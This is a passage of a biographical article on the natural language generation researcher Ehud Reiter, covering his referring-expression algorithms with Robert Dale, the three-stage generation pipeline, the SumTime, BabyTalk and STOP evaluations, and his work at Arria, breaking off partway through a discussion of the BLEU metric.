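# Ehud Reiter: professional biography of a natural language generation researcher

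## Education, early jobs and the work with Robert Dale

Ehud Reiter is an emeritus professor of computing science at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland. Since the late 1980s he has worked on natural language generation (NLG), in which computers produce text in English or another human language. His best-known early work, much of it with the computational linguist Robert Dale, concerns how a program should describe an object and how developers should divide a text-generating system into parts. According to the *About* page on his website, he is now interested in evaluation and healthcare applications.

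The meaning of "NLG" has widened during Reiter's career. His 2000 textbook with Dale limited the field to systems that start from non-linguistic information, such as a database or sensor readings. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation Techniques* (2019) quotes the definition in full. In the preface to his second book, *Natural Language Generation* (2024), Reiter dropped that limit and described NLG only as using AI techniques to produce texts. The wider sense includes ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs), whose input is usually text.

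The systems of 1990 used rules and dictionaries that people wrote by hand. A dictionary entry might pair the English word "sister" with the data structure "sibling, sex: female". The program replaced pieces of data with words until it had recoded the whole message, then applied grammar rules to put the words in order. A developer could trace each word of the output to a rule, but had to write new rules for a new subject. An LLM, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly making that prediction. It can write fluently about almost anything without hand-written rules, but it also produces false statements that no one can trace to a rule.

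### Harvard, Edinburgh and CoGenTex

Reiter took his BA, MA and PhD at Harvard University, according to the biography in *Data-To-Text*, an announcement by the Spanish research centre CiTIUS of a lecture he gave in 2018. He completed the doctorate in 1990 with a thesis called "Generating Appropriate Natural Language Object Descriptions". The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ehud Baruch Reiter* page lists his supervisor as Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who pioneered computational models of discourse, which describe how sentences in a conversation or text relate to each other. His doctoral work also produced FN, a program that built noun phrases. *Avoiding Unwanted Conversational Implicatures in Text and Graphics* (Marks and Reiter, 1990) presented FN alongside ANDD, a program that addressed the same problem of unwanted implicatures in diagrams.

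He went from Harvard to the University of Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence as a research fellow, where he worked on IDAS, a prototype that generated online help for users of complex machinery. The CiTIUS biography also lists a post as research associate at University College Cork.

In 1993 Reiter moved to industry, joining CoGenTex, a small American firm that had released the Forecast Generator, or FoG, the year before. FoG wrote weather forecasts in English and French for Environment Canada. Forecasters could edit a picture of the weather system on screen. An analysis module then extracted the main points from the data, and two other modules turned these into text, one for each language. Reiter (2022), in *FoG*, calls it the world's first commercial NLG system and says he joined the company because he was so excited by it. None of the projects he worked on there reached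 commercial use. FoG fell out of use in 1995, largely, he believes, because the forecasters and even Environment Canada's IT staff had to ask CoGenTex for every modification. He left the company that year and became a lecturer at Aberdeen in August.

### The shortest description

A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one object from others, such as "the large black dog". Software that gives instructions often has to produce such phrases and choose which attributes to mention in each. Robert Dale wrote his Edinburgh doctoral thesis on the subject, *Generating Referring Expressions in a Domain of Objects and Processes* (1988), and in 1989 he proposed that a system should mention as few attributes as possible.

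The case for brevity came from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Suppose a room contains one table and someone says "Sit by the brown wooden table". The listener can find the table, but may infer that its colour and material matter. Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature, and Reiter's thesis was about how a program can avoid causing false ones.

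His main result concerned the cost of brevity. Imagine seven dogs. The target is large, black and long-haired, and the other six are distractors, objects that the listener might confuse with it. The word "dog" is no help here, so the attributes have to do the work:

| Attribute of the target | Distractors it rules out |
|---|---|
| large | 1, 2, 3 |
| black | 4, 5, 6 |
| long-haired | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

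A description succeeds if its attributes together rule out all six distractors. "Large" and "black" do this, and no single attribute does, so "the large black dog" is the shortest description.

This is the set cover problem, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets in a collection that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the distractors, and each attribute corresponds to the set of distractors it rules out. One can also turn any set cover problem into a scene with objects to describe, so a program that always found the shortest description would also solve set cover. Set cover is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a method that solves any NP-hard problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

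Reiter, in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Conversational Implicatures* (1990), put numbers on the difficulty. The obvious method tries every description with one attribute, then every description with two, and so on. If the target has N usable attributes and the shortest description needs L of them, the number of descriptions to try is at most

C(N, 1) + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, L),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes from N. The dogs need six tries at most. With 10 attributes and a shortest description of three, the figure is 175; with 20 and four it is over 6,000; with 50 and five it passes 2,000,000. A modern laptop would get through two million simple checks in a moment, so these particular figures no longer frighten anyone, but the growth is the same as it was. The proof is also about the worst case. Reiter allowed that some algorithm might perform acceptably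 in almost all realistic scenes, and asked only that its designers work out when it would fail.

The greedy algorithm needs less computation. At each step it adds the attribute that rules out the most remaining distractors. In the dog example it starts with "long-haired", which rules out four and leaves dogs 3 and 6. "Large" rules out only dog 3 and "black" only dog 6, so the algorithm adds both and produces "the large black long-haired dog". It doesn't then remove "long-haired", even though "large" and "black" are enough to identify the dog.

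In *My Eureka moments in research*, Reiter (2026) recalls showing that finding the shortest description is NP-hard and suggesting a greedy algorithm instead. In a footnote to his 1990 paper, however, he pointed out that Dale's 1989 program was already, in effect, the greedy algorithm, so it ran fast but did not always find the minimal description Dale wanted. Reiter's contribution was the proof and a replacement for Dale's goal.

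He called the replacement Local Brevity. A description satisfies this rule if it cannot be shortened by replacing several attributes with a single new one. A companion rule forbids unnecessary attributes. A program can start with the greedy algorithm's description and shorten it. In the dog example, it would check whether each attribute can be deleted, remove "long-haired", and arrive at "the large black dog". In other scenes it may stop at a description that is not the shortest possible, a trade-off for finishing quickly.

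The companion rule has to apply to attributes, not words. A child might have a pumpkin in one hand and a slice of pumpkin pie in the other. Deleting "slice", "of" and "pie" from "the child holding a slice of pumpkin pie" leaves "the child holding a pumpkin", which is also true but has a different grammatical structure. A program would have to test every subset of the words to be sure of catching such cases, and Reiter proved that version NP-hard as well.

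### The incremental algorithm

At Edinburgh, Reiter and Dale worked on the problem together and came to think that they had both been optimising too much. They presented a simpler method at a conference in 1992. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994), published in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1995, gives the full account. By then Dale was at a Microsoft institute in Sydney and Reiter was at CoGenTex.

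Their incremental algorithm goes once through a fixed list of attributes in order of preference, such as type, colour and size. It adds each attribute that rules out at least one remaining distractor, and stops when no distractors remain. It never removes an attribute it has added, and it always includes a noun. It uses "dog" rather than "chihuahua" unless the narrower word would rule out more distractors.

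Given the list "type, colour, size, hair", the program skips "dog" at first because all seven animals are dogs. "Black" rules out dogs 4, 5 and 6, and "large" rules out 1, 2 and 3. The program then adds the noun to produce "the large black dog". If hair came first on the list, the same program would keep "long-haired" and finish with three attributes. The quality of the output therefore depends heavily on the list, and developers have to write a new one for each subject. For the electronic machinery in IDAS, the list began with type, colour and label.

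The method is fast because it never compares attributes with each other. Its running time grows with the number of distractors multiplied by the number of attributes in the finished phrase, whereas the greedy algorithm's is also multiplied by the number of attributes available. But Dale and Reiter argued for the method mainly from evidence about how people speak. In a typical experiment, a person sees a white bird, a black cup and a white cup and has to identify the bird. "The bird" would be enough, yet people generally say "the white bird". The psychologist Thomas Pechmann also found in eye-tracking experiments that speakers begin to talk before they have looked at all the alternatives. Someone who notices the black cup first may say "white" to exclude it, then see the white cup and add "bird" when "white" has already been spoken.

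An algorithm that commits to each attribute as it goes will produce the same sort of redundancy. The greedy algorithm can also produce redundant words, but it must examine every distractor before it picks its first word, which does not fit the eye-tracking results.

This was a change from the 1990 paper, which had treated a superfluous "brown wooden" as a fault that would mislead the listener. If people routinely add such words, listeners cannot be drawing false conclusions every time, so Dale and Reiter conceded that a program need not eliminate all redundancy. They acknowledged that some of their evidence was thin. A colleague had warned them that people in a laboratory may assume that every feature of a picture is there for a reason, and Dale and Reiter's ideas about which attributes speakers prefer came partly from a single transcript of two people assembling garden furniture. They also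 acknowledged that a program ought to produce what listeners understand, which need not be what speakers say, but argued that if people manage without the extra optimisation, it is probably not worth much computing effort.

The algorithm did well in IDAS, but nearly all the phrases IDAS generated had at most two modifiers, so IDAS seldom tested it on the hard cases that had motivated the thesis. According to Reiter, the paper became his most-cited journal article.

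### The three-stage pipeline

Choosing a referring expression is one small task among many in a complete generation system. Reiter studied how developers were combining these tasks, mostly while he was still at Edinburgh, and published the results after moving to CoGenTex. *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994) compared five recent systems built with applications in mind: FUF from Columbia University, JOYCE from Odyssey Research Associates, PENMAN from the Information Sciences Institute, SPOKESMAN from BBN, and Reiter's own IDAS. Although their builders held quite different theories of language, all five systems used a pipeline, in which each module passes its result to the next and receives no feedback from later modules.

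Five systems is a small sample. Reiter had helped build one of them, and by the time the paper appeared he worked for a firm closely connected with another. He admitted that the selection was somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to tell him what he had missed. The most persuasive evidence for the finding is that several of the builders chose a pipeline despite having theoretical reasons to do something else. Reiter was one of them. In his doctoral research he had argued against a common method of choosing words, but he used that method in IDAS.

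He and Dale made the design the backbone of *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2000. Its stages are document planning, microplanning and surface realisation. A few invented wind readings for a marine forecast show what each one does:

| Time | Direction | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | S | 18 |
| 09:00 | S | 19 |
| 12:00 | SSE | 23 |
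| 15:00 | SSE | 24 |

Document planning determines what to say and in what order. Reporting four readings separately would make a tedious forecast, so the planner groups similar neighbouring readings into a southerly wind of 18–19 knots in the morning and a south-south-easterly wind of 23–24 knots from midday. It then puts the two groups in order of time, but they are still data that has not yet been put into words.

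Microplanning determines how to express the content in words. A wind shift from south to south-south-east is anticlockwise, which forecasters call "backing" (a clockwise shift is "veering"). The microplanner selects "backing" for the change of direction and "increasing" for the change of speed, turns 12:00 into "by midday", and merges the two facts into one sentence. In a text about objects, it would also run the incremental algorithm.

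Surface realisation applies the grammar. It puts the verbs into their "-ing" form, sets the word order and adds punctuation. The result is "Southerly 18–19 knots, backing south-south-easterly and increasing 23–24 by midday."

The objection to this arrangement is that an earlier decision about language sometimes depends on a later one. Reiter took an example from the linguists Laurence Danlos and Fiammetta Namer. The French pronouns *le* and *la* distinguish masculine from feminine, but both become *l'* before a vowel. A pipeline chooses the pronoun before the next word has been chosen, so it can produce an ambiguous sentence without detecting the ambiguity.

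Reiter accepted the point but defended the pipeline on engineering grounds. A one-way pipeline of N modules has N − 1 connections for developers to build and debug, while a system in which every module sends data to every other has N(N − 1). With five modules, that is 4 connections compared with 20. He argued that in most sentences readers can tell from context what *l'* refers to, and that the program can avoid pronouns where a mistake would matter. He acknowledged that he had no measurements showing the trade-off was worthwhile. His evidence was that the builders had all made it.

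He also suggested, more speculatively, that human speech works in a similar way. Some people with brain damage can form grammatical sentences but cannot organise them into a coherent whole, and others have the reverse problem, which suggests separate modules. However, speakers catch and repair their own errors, which implies at least some feedback.

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) reports that existing surveys typically treat some version of the pipeline as the "consensus" architecture, although several of those surveys are by Reiter himself. In 2007 he added stages to the start of the pipeline to handle raw sensor data. In *This 22-Year-Old Book on NLG is Still Relevant* (2022), Reiter judged that the book's concepts had lasted better than its technology. He said that the chapter on surface realisation had aged worst and that none of the realisers it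 describes were still in use. He thought an accurate title would now be "Building Data-to-Text Systems", since the book does not deal with systems that take text as input.

### Does current AI rest on this work?

When Reiter retired from the University of Aberdeen in 2026, the university wrote in a retirement notice, *Ehud Reiter*, that modern AI models "rely heavily on principles that Professor Reiter and his peers helped define". The principles it lists are how machines decide what to say and how to say it, and how they adapt to different audiences.

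Those are fair descriptions of document planning and microplanning. But an LLM has no document planner or microplanner. It learns to produce text from examples, and whatever planning it does is spread through its learned parameters. Histories of LLMs usually trace them to neural translation models and the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, not to rule-based NLG. The notice cites no evidence that LLM developers drew on the pipeline. Its claim is wrong as an account of where the technology came from, but reasonable if "principles" means the list of decisions that any writer, human or machine, has to make. Reiter and Dale did a good deal to draw up that list.

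*RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline* (Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft, 2026) gives a better argument for the pipeline's relevance. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way of making an LLM more accurate. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, then passes them to the LLM with instructions, called a prompt, and the LLM writes the answer. Sivaprasad and colleagues match these steps to the stages of the old pipeline. Search and ranking select the content, as a document planner does. The prompt influences the plan and the choice of words. The LLM turns the material into fluent sentences, as surface realisation did. On this reading, RAG restores some of the separation between stages that neural networks had removed.

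The match is loose in places, as the authors point out. A rule-based planner selects facts for a known purpose, while a search engine returns the closest match it can find, which may be the wrong one. A traditional realiser could express only what it received, whereas an LLM also has knowledge from training and can ignore or contradict the retrieved passages, so it is still making decisions about content at what should be the last step. The paper is a conceptual analysis without experiments, and its three authors work in Reiter's old department and thank him for discussions. The resemblance also doesn't show that RAG came from the earlier approach, since RAG caught on because LLMs got facts wrong. The comparison does help developers find the cause of a bad answer, because they can test separately whether the search missed the right passage, the prompt gave poor guidance or the LLM didn't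 follow the retrieved passages.

Reiter's own claim is close to this, and narrower than his university's. In his 2026 recollections he writes that he has often seen people start with a one-step approach, whether fill-in-the-blank templates or an LLM, and move towards a structured pipeline once they have to debug, adapt and maintain a complex system. He does not say how many such cases he has seen. He also spent years at a company that sold pipeline systems, so he was well placed to see teams switch and less likely to meet teams that were happy without a pipeline. But he made the same engineering argument in 1994, and it does not depend on how the text is written within each stage.

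## From weather forecasts and neonatal wards to Arria NLG

After arriving at Aberdeen in 1995, Reiter built systems that, like FoG, turn numbers into text for people who have to act on them. By 2007 the university's NLG group, under Chris Mellish, had four academics, three research fellows and several doctoral students. In *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, Reiter (2022) says he thinks it was the biggest in the world at the time. One of the four academics, Yaji Sripada, worked with Reiter on weather forecasts and hospital summaries and then founded a company with him.

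### SumTime and the meaning of "by evening"

The SumTime project studied how to summarise time series, which are repeated measurements of the same thing over time. Its main system, SumTime-Mousam, generated marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs from the output of a numerical weather simulation. Weathernews (UK), a private forecasting company, used it to draft about 150 forecasts a day, which forecasters edited before sending them to clients.

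The program needed rules for choosing words, so the team had to find out what forecasters meant by theirs. In *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) describe holding sessions with expert meteorologists and studying a corpus of forecasts. The corpus included the simulation data that the forecasters had looked at, so the team could compare a phrase with the data it was based on. In *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, Reiter and Sripada (2002) made this comparison for 1,099 forecasts by five forecasters.

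A forecast from October 2000 shows the method. The forecaster wrote that the wind would back to south-south-west at 10–14 knots "by midday", then veer to south-west at 24–28 "by evening". In the simulation, which gave a reading every three hours, the first south-south-westerly reading between 10 and 14 knots was at 12:00, and the first south-westerly reading between 24 and 28 was at 00:00. So "by midday" meant noon and, for this forecaster, "by evening" meant midnight.

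Across the corpus, all five forecasters mostly used "by midday" to mean 12:00, but they disagreed about "by evening". The forecaster who wrote the October forecast used it to mean midnight in 35 of 61 cases and 18:00 in only one. A colleague used it to mean 18:00 in 22 of 29 cases. The method is indirect, since forecasters also had satellite maps and might disagree with the simulation about when a change would come. That would add noise to each person's results, but it would not easily produce such a consistent difference between two people.

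Clients received forecasts from all five. In *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, an article he later wrote for Arria's website, Reiter imagines a forecaster who predicts heavy winds "by evening" and means 18:00. A rig crew that takes the phrase to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00.

The same problem appeared in SumTime's work on gas turbines, where two experts described 38 fragments of sensor data and never produced the same description. Both called six signals "oscillations", but one also used the word for two others. Reiter and Sripada then asked 21 staff and postgraduates at Aberdeen what it takes to "know Java", the programming language. Thirteen thought a person knew Java if they could write programs only within a single class, Java's basic unit of code.

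These findings were also relevant to Reiter's earlier work with Dale. Their incremental algorithm assumes that the listener applies words as the program does, so that "the red book" identifies the red one. If people disagree about which books count as red, an extra attribute, as in "the thin red book", gives the listener another way to identify the right one. Reiter and Dale had come to tolerate such redundancy, and now Reiter and Sripada had a reason to add it deliberately.

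### Did readers prefer the computer's forecasts?

SumTime-Mousam used fixed rules to turn data into words. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) report in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* that it avoided words that only a few forecasters used or that forecasters interpreted differently. They then tested its output on people who read marine forecasts.

Reiter describes the design and results of the evaluation in the lecture slides *NLG Evaluation*. The team used five sets of weather data and prepared three texts for each: one by SumTime, one by a forecaster, and a hybrid that gave the forecaster's content in SumTime's wording. Each of the 73 readers saw two of the three versions for a given set and said which was more appropriate, more accurate and easier to read.

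| Question | Version compared with the human text | Preferred that version | Preferred the human text | No difference | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | SumTime | 41% | 36% | 23% | above 0.1 |
| Easier to read | Hybrid | 51% | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 |
| More accurate | SumTime | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| More accurate | Hybrid | 45% | 36% | 19% | above 0.1 |
| More appropriate | SumTime | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
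| More appropriate | Hybrid | 38% | 28% | 34% | above 0.1 |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if readers had no real preference. In the hybrid rows, the two texts have the same content and differ only in wording. Readers who had a preference there found SumTime's wording easier to read by three to one. The full SumTime text had no clear advantage in readability, probably because its choice of content offset some of the benefit of its wording, although readers judged it more accurate and more appropriate.

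Reiter and colleagues wrote that this might be the first evaluation to show computer-generated texts beating human ones. It showed that readers preferred the computer's texts in five weather situations and one very stylised kind of writing, but it did not measure whether anyone on a rig made a better decision. The program was not a better forecaster, since it worked from numbers that the meteorologists could correct first. Its advantage was consistency, which is hard for five busy people to achieve. Reiter now compares the result with talk of "super human AI", but the comparison holds only for this narrow skill.

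The forecasters who edited the drafts were more critical. The team compared 2,728 drafts from the summer of 2003 with the versions that went to clients, and found that forecasters had left 60% of the phrases unchanged. Some edits corrected real weaknesses, especially in the program's selection of which weather changes to mention. Others were matters of taste, and three forecasters regularly replaced "easing" with "decreasing". Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of phrases, and the one who edited 93% was among the most experienced.

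Weathernews eventually stopped using the system. According to Reiter (2019), in *Why isnt Research Software such as BabyTalk Used?*, adapting the software as circumstances changed took too much time and effort, and some staff had concerns about the system. FoG had faced much the same problems.

### BabyTalk and the architecture of 2007

BabyTalk applied data-to-text methods to a harder subject, the condition of sick and premature babies. Its researchers worked with the neonatal intensive care unit at the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary and built three systems that summarised data about the babies. BT45 summarised 45 minutes of data to help doctors and nurses decide what to do next. BT-Nurse covered 12 hours, for nurses handing over at the end of a shift. BT-Family covered 24 hours, for parents who wanted to know how their baby was doing.

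A weather simulation produces tidy numbers. A hospital monitor records every loose sensor, and the staff's notes of treatments and observations arrive in a different form altogether. The pipeline in Reiter and Dale's textbook began with deciding what to say, and BabyTalk had to do a good deal of work before that point. Reiter (2007), in *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, therefore put two stages in front of it and treated microplanning and surface realisation as one, which made four stages in all. An invented episode on the ward shows what each contributes:

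| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal analysis | Oxygen saturation falls from 94% to 70% at 10:40, and heart rate from 150 to 85. A one-second reading of zero is noise. |
| Data interpretation | The two falls belong together and matter medically. Staff recorded suctioning the baby's airway at 10:39, a likely cause. |
| Document planning | Report the suction first, then both falls, then the recovery. Leave out the noise. |
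| Microplanning and realisation | "After suction at 10:39, oxygen saturation fell to 70% and heart rate to 85. Both recovered within two minutes." |

Signal analysis needs mathematics and very little medicine, while data interpretation needs someone who knows that suction can cause such a fall. Reiter argued for separating them partly because data scientists, clinicians and linguists could then each work on the stage they understood. In 2007 he expected machine learning to be useful only for signal analysis. By 2022 he accepted that it could work in any stage, but he still believed, without offering a head-to-head test, that separate modules would beat a single "end-to-end" model on complex tasks.

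Later researchers applied neural networks to the same problem. *TCube* (2021), which presents a neural system for narrating time series in any subject area, credits Reiter's group with "significant groundwork" and concludes from SumTime that expert knowledge of the subject is important. Because the TCube system is meant to cover all subjects, it has to work with much less of that knowledge and leaves out a good part of the group's method.

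The 2007 paper also introduced an early version of SimpleNLG, a software library for surface realisation. A programmer supplies the parts of a sentence, such as the subject "nurse", the verb "check", the object "baby" and the past tense, and the library returns "The nurse checked the baby." If the programmer asks for the negative, it produces "did not check". The library doesn't select content, so it can be added to almost any system that does. The University of Aberdeen's *Mainstream communication of big data using natural language generation (NLG)*, a record of the research's economic impact, dates the open-source library to 2009. Its users included the travel company Trivago, for hotel descriptions, and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk.

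### Two tests of BabyTalk

The partners in BabyTalk had different questions about the system. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, explain that the doctors wanted to test whether babies did better with it, ideally by using it for half the babies on a ward. The psychologists wanted to know whether text helps people make decisions, and a commercial software house wanted to know whether the product would make money and how much it would cost to move it to another hospital. The psychologists' experiment came first because the doctors' trial would have been unethical without good evidence that the software worked.

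*Task-Based Evaluation of NLG Systems* (Reiter, 2011) describes the design. The team took 24 episodes from the records of babies who had been in the unit five years earlier and presented each one as a graph, a BT45 text and a text by a human writer. Senior doctors decided what the right action would have been. Then 35 doctors and nurses looked at the episodes and chose an action, which could be to do nothing. For each episode, a third of them saw the graph, a third the BT45 text and a third the human text. Everyone saw the same number of each, so a few unusually good clinicians could not skew the result.

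They chose correctly 39% of the time with the human texts, 34% with BT45 and 33% with the graphs. The difference between BT45 and the graphs was not significant, but the human summaries showed that a text could do better than either. BT45 did badly in episodes where the right response was to leave the baby alone or to recognise a faulty sensor, which is a worrying weakness in a decision aid because an unnecessary intervention can do harm.

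Reiter recalls thinking this was the best NLG evaluation he had been involved in. The clinicians disliked it. The participants sat in an experiment room and read about babies they did not remember. On the ward, they would have cared for the same babies for weeks and could have looked at them, which is one of the main ways neonatal staff judge how a baby is doing. A summary that helps someone unfamiliar with the case might add nothing for a nurse at the cot, or might help in ways the experiment could not detect.

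For BT-Nurse, the clinicians insisted on a trial on the ward. For about a month, nurses used the summaries at the beginning and end of shifts for babies in their care. The medical ethics committee required a research nurse to read every text first and remove any with errors that might harm a patient, but she removed none. The nurses agreed that 90% of the texts were understandable, 70% accurate and 60% helpful. In their comments, they asked for more content and reported software bugs, and a few described texts that had really helped them.

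The BT45 experiment cost about £20,000 and took six months. The more realistic ward trial cost about £50,000 and took 18 months, largely because the team had to employ a software engineer for a year to make the program fit for a hospital. The trial also dropped the comparison with graphs and human summaries, and nobody measured what happened to the babies.

Instead, the trial relied on nurses' opinions. Reiter and Belz cite an earlier experiment by Law and colleagues in which neonatal staff preferred graphs to written summaries but made better decisions with the summaries. A nurse who calls a text helpful may therefore be wrong about its effect on her decisions. The ward trial is good evidence that BT-Nurse could run in a working unit without producing dangerous texts, but weaker evidence that it improved care. Reiter nevertheless came to agree with the clinicians, having previously put experimental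 control first.

### Why the hospital stopped using it

The hospital never used BT45 in routine care, and it used BT-Nurse only for the trial. Both systems could affect treatment, so they needed regulatory approval. The BT-Nurse trial was allowed to run only if someone checked every text, and no hospital would pay a senior nurse to do that indefinitely.

BT-Family lasted longer, for a few years, because it did not influence treatment. Often one parent stayed at the hospital while the other looked after their other children. The parent at home wanted to read the report online, but the hospital's data protection policy did not allow clinical data on the internet. The team argued that parents should control the data, but could not change the policy. Use of BT-Family ended after a major change to the hospital's computer systems, which would have required extensive updates to the software.

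A commercial version of BabyTalk had been possible. A medical informatics company asked how much it would cost to get the system running in other hospitals, and how much effort the Edinburgh installation would need if IT systems or clinical practices changed. The researchers answered "a lot" and "quite a bit", and the company lost interest. A few hospital staff also had concerns about the system. Reiter says he can discuss these concerns with his students but not in print.

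He concludes that nobody should expect research projects to produce deployable software, because they exist to test hypotheses and a commercial version would probably need a complete rewrite. One reader of his post replied that the rewrite would be much cheaper if researchers planned for it from the start. BabyTalk partly supports both views. Maintainable code would have helped BT-Family survive the computer change, but it would not have won regulatory approval for BT45 or changed the hospital's internet policy.

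### Data2Text and Arria NLG

In 2009 Reiter and Sripada founded Data2Text to sell the technology, together with Ross Turner, a former doctoral student in the Aberdeen group, and Ian Davy, a meteorologist who had worked on SumTime. Some lists of the founders also include John Perry. The university's record and Arria's account both date the spinout to 2009. The company concentrated on weather and on data from oil and gas platforms, which was close to SumTime's work.

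Arria NLG began as a separate software development and marketing firm. It bought 20% of Data2Text in May 2012 and the remaining 80% in late 2013. In December 2013 it floated on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, at a valuation of over £160 million. Its shares plunged as it looked for funds, and it later left the exchange. It has since raised over $100 million privately. In 2018 it acquired a New Zealand parent company and moved its headquarters to Morristown, New Jersey. By about 2020 it employed over 100 people, 47 of them in Britain.

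Reiter and Sripada became its chief scientists while keeping their university posts. The university describes this as a part-time secondment, though Reiter recalls that in the 2010s he mostly worked for Arria. He directed the core technology and supervised particular projects, and he and Sripada obtained over 30 patents between 2014 and 2020. He was still writing for the company's website in 2022. He and the university also held founders' shares, so they had a financial interest in the company whose success they described.

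Arria's customers included the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, for financial reports, and the BBC, which used its software to generate stories about the British general election of December 2019. Reiter drew four points from the BBC project: the texts had to communicate a definite meaning, there was no corpus, accuracy mattered most, and the domain experts wanted control.

Suppose a party won a seat by 9,000 votes at the previous election and by 400 this time. The program receives the two results and calculates the fall in the majority. It puts the winner first, chooses a phrase such as "narrowly held", and builds the sentence. Without a corpus of matching results and stories, developers cannot train a model to do this from examples, so they have to write rules. The rules also let an editor decide how small a majority must be to count as narrow, and apply that decision in every constituency.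 The word "narrowly" raises the same problem for journalists that "by evening" raised for forecasters. A fluent story is still no use to the broadcaster if it names the wrong winner.

Reiter wrote that most of the applied systems he had worked on faced similar constraints. These constraints also favoured the rule-based software that Arria sold, but other suppliers faced the same demand for accuracy. In 2019 neural systems still made many factual mistakes, and a news organisation could not publish an election result without being sure it was correct.

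### Projects that collapsed

Reiter writes that he saw several projects at Arria collapse because the academics running them, "including me", had put far too little effort into understanding what the people involved needed. He considers this one of the most important insights of his career, and adds that most academics in the field have little interest in user requirements or experience with them.

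Reiter does not name any project or customer, or say how many "several" was, so nobody outside the company can check whether requirements were the main cause. Commercial confidentiality is a likely reason he left out these details. In *Working in Universities vs Companies*, he writes that firms often restrict what their researchers discuss, and that negative results about a company's technology can be hard to publish. Still, he blames himself as well as others, and has little to gain from inventing the failures.

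With BT-Family, parents needed a report they could read at home, the hospital needed to keep clinical data off the internet, and its IT staff needed software that could keep working after a change of systems. A program could write an excellent summary of a baby's day and still not meet the needs of the hospital or its IT staff.

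## Research on how to test generated text, with Anya Belz and Craig Thomson

Before BabyTalk, Reiter had run one large experiment on how generated texts affect the people who receive them. The result was disappointing, and over the next 25 years much of his research was on how to test whether generated texts are good. He worked mainly with Anya Belz, a computational linguist then at the University of Brighton, and Craig Thomson, one of his students at Aberdeen.

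### Letters to smokers

STOP was a program that wrote personal letters encouraging people to quit smoking. Each smoker filled in a four-page paper questionnaire. The program used the answers to sort smokers into seven categories, according to whether they intended to stop and how their reasons for smoking compared with their reasons against it. It then selected passages to suit each smoker's answers, so someone who worried about gaining weight would read about that.

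*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001), which Reiter co-wrote, reports the randomised controlled trial of STOP. Such a trial assigns treatments by chance, so any large difference in outcome is probably due to the treatment. The team wrote to 7,427 patients of six general practices in Aberdeen, and 2,553 smokers took part. About a third received a STOP letter, another third received a standard letter, essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire, and the rest received only a note of thanks. Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The team asked them for saliva samples and confirmed that 89 had stopped.

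| Letter | Smokers | Confirmed quitters | Quit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by STOP | 857 | 30 | 3.5% | 2.3–4.7% |
| Standard | 846 | 37 | 4.4% | 3.0–5.8% |
| None | 850 | 22 | 2.6% | 1.5–3.7% |

Tailoring showed no benefit. The standard letter had a higher quit rate than the tailored letter, but the difference could have been due to chance. The standard letter cost about £89 per additional quitter, which was good value if the effect was real (the adjusted comparison with no letter had a p value of 0.07).

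The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. The designers expected 8% of the control group to stop and wanted to be able to detect a rise to 13%. Since so few people stopped in any group, the results are evidence against a large advantage for tailoring but don't rule out a small one.

Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (2001), considered four explanations. Perhaps a letter from the doctor helps, and its wording hardly matters. Perhaps tailoring works only with much more knowledge than a multiple-choice form can supply. For example, one mother in a pilot study had failed to stop smoking because of the stress of a child's tantrum. The tailoring rules may also have been wrong. They followed a theory of "stages of change", and as a result only about a third of the tailored letters gave practical tips on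 stopping, whereas every standard letter did. The lack of such tips was the most common complaint about content. Finally, the letters may have helped heavy or discouraged smokers, but the trial included too few of them to prove it.

The trial cost about £75,000 and took 20 months, but its results did not show which of these explanations was right. Smaller experiments on STOP produced clearer results for far less money. In one, a program that revised its draft to fit four pages did better than a conventional pipeline, the design Reiter had recommended for most systems. But none of these experiments could show whether the letters worked, and the smokers' reactions would have been a poor guide. The smokers were more likely to remember the tailored letter than the standard one (64% against 46%) and more likely to keep it.

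In *Lessons from a failure* (2003), Reiter, Robertson and Liesl Osman presented the result to AI researchers and argued that the field should publish more negative findings. Reiter and his colleagues had already pointed out that medical researchers treat a single trial as one data point and look for patterns across many. Those patterns are unreliable if people publish only their successes.

### What BLEU measures

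Few researchers could afford a trial like STOP's. From 2002, machine translation developers had a very cheap alternative called BLEU, which scores a text by how many of its word sequences also appear in human-written reference texts. NLG researchers began to use it too.

Take part of a forecast from the SumTime corpus, "then falling variable 4–8 by late evening", in which "late evening" means midnight. Suppose one program writes "then falling variable 4–8 by midnight", which is correct, and another writes "then falling variable 4–8 by late morning", which is wrong. BLEU works out the proportion of each output's sequences of one, two, three and four words that appear in the reference:

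| | "by midnight" (correct) | "by late morning" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
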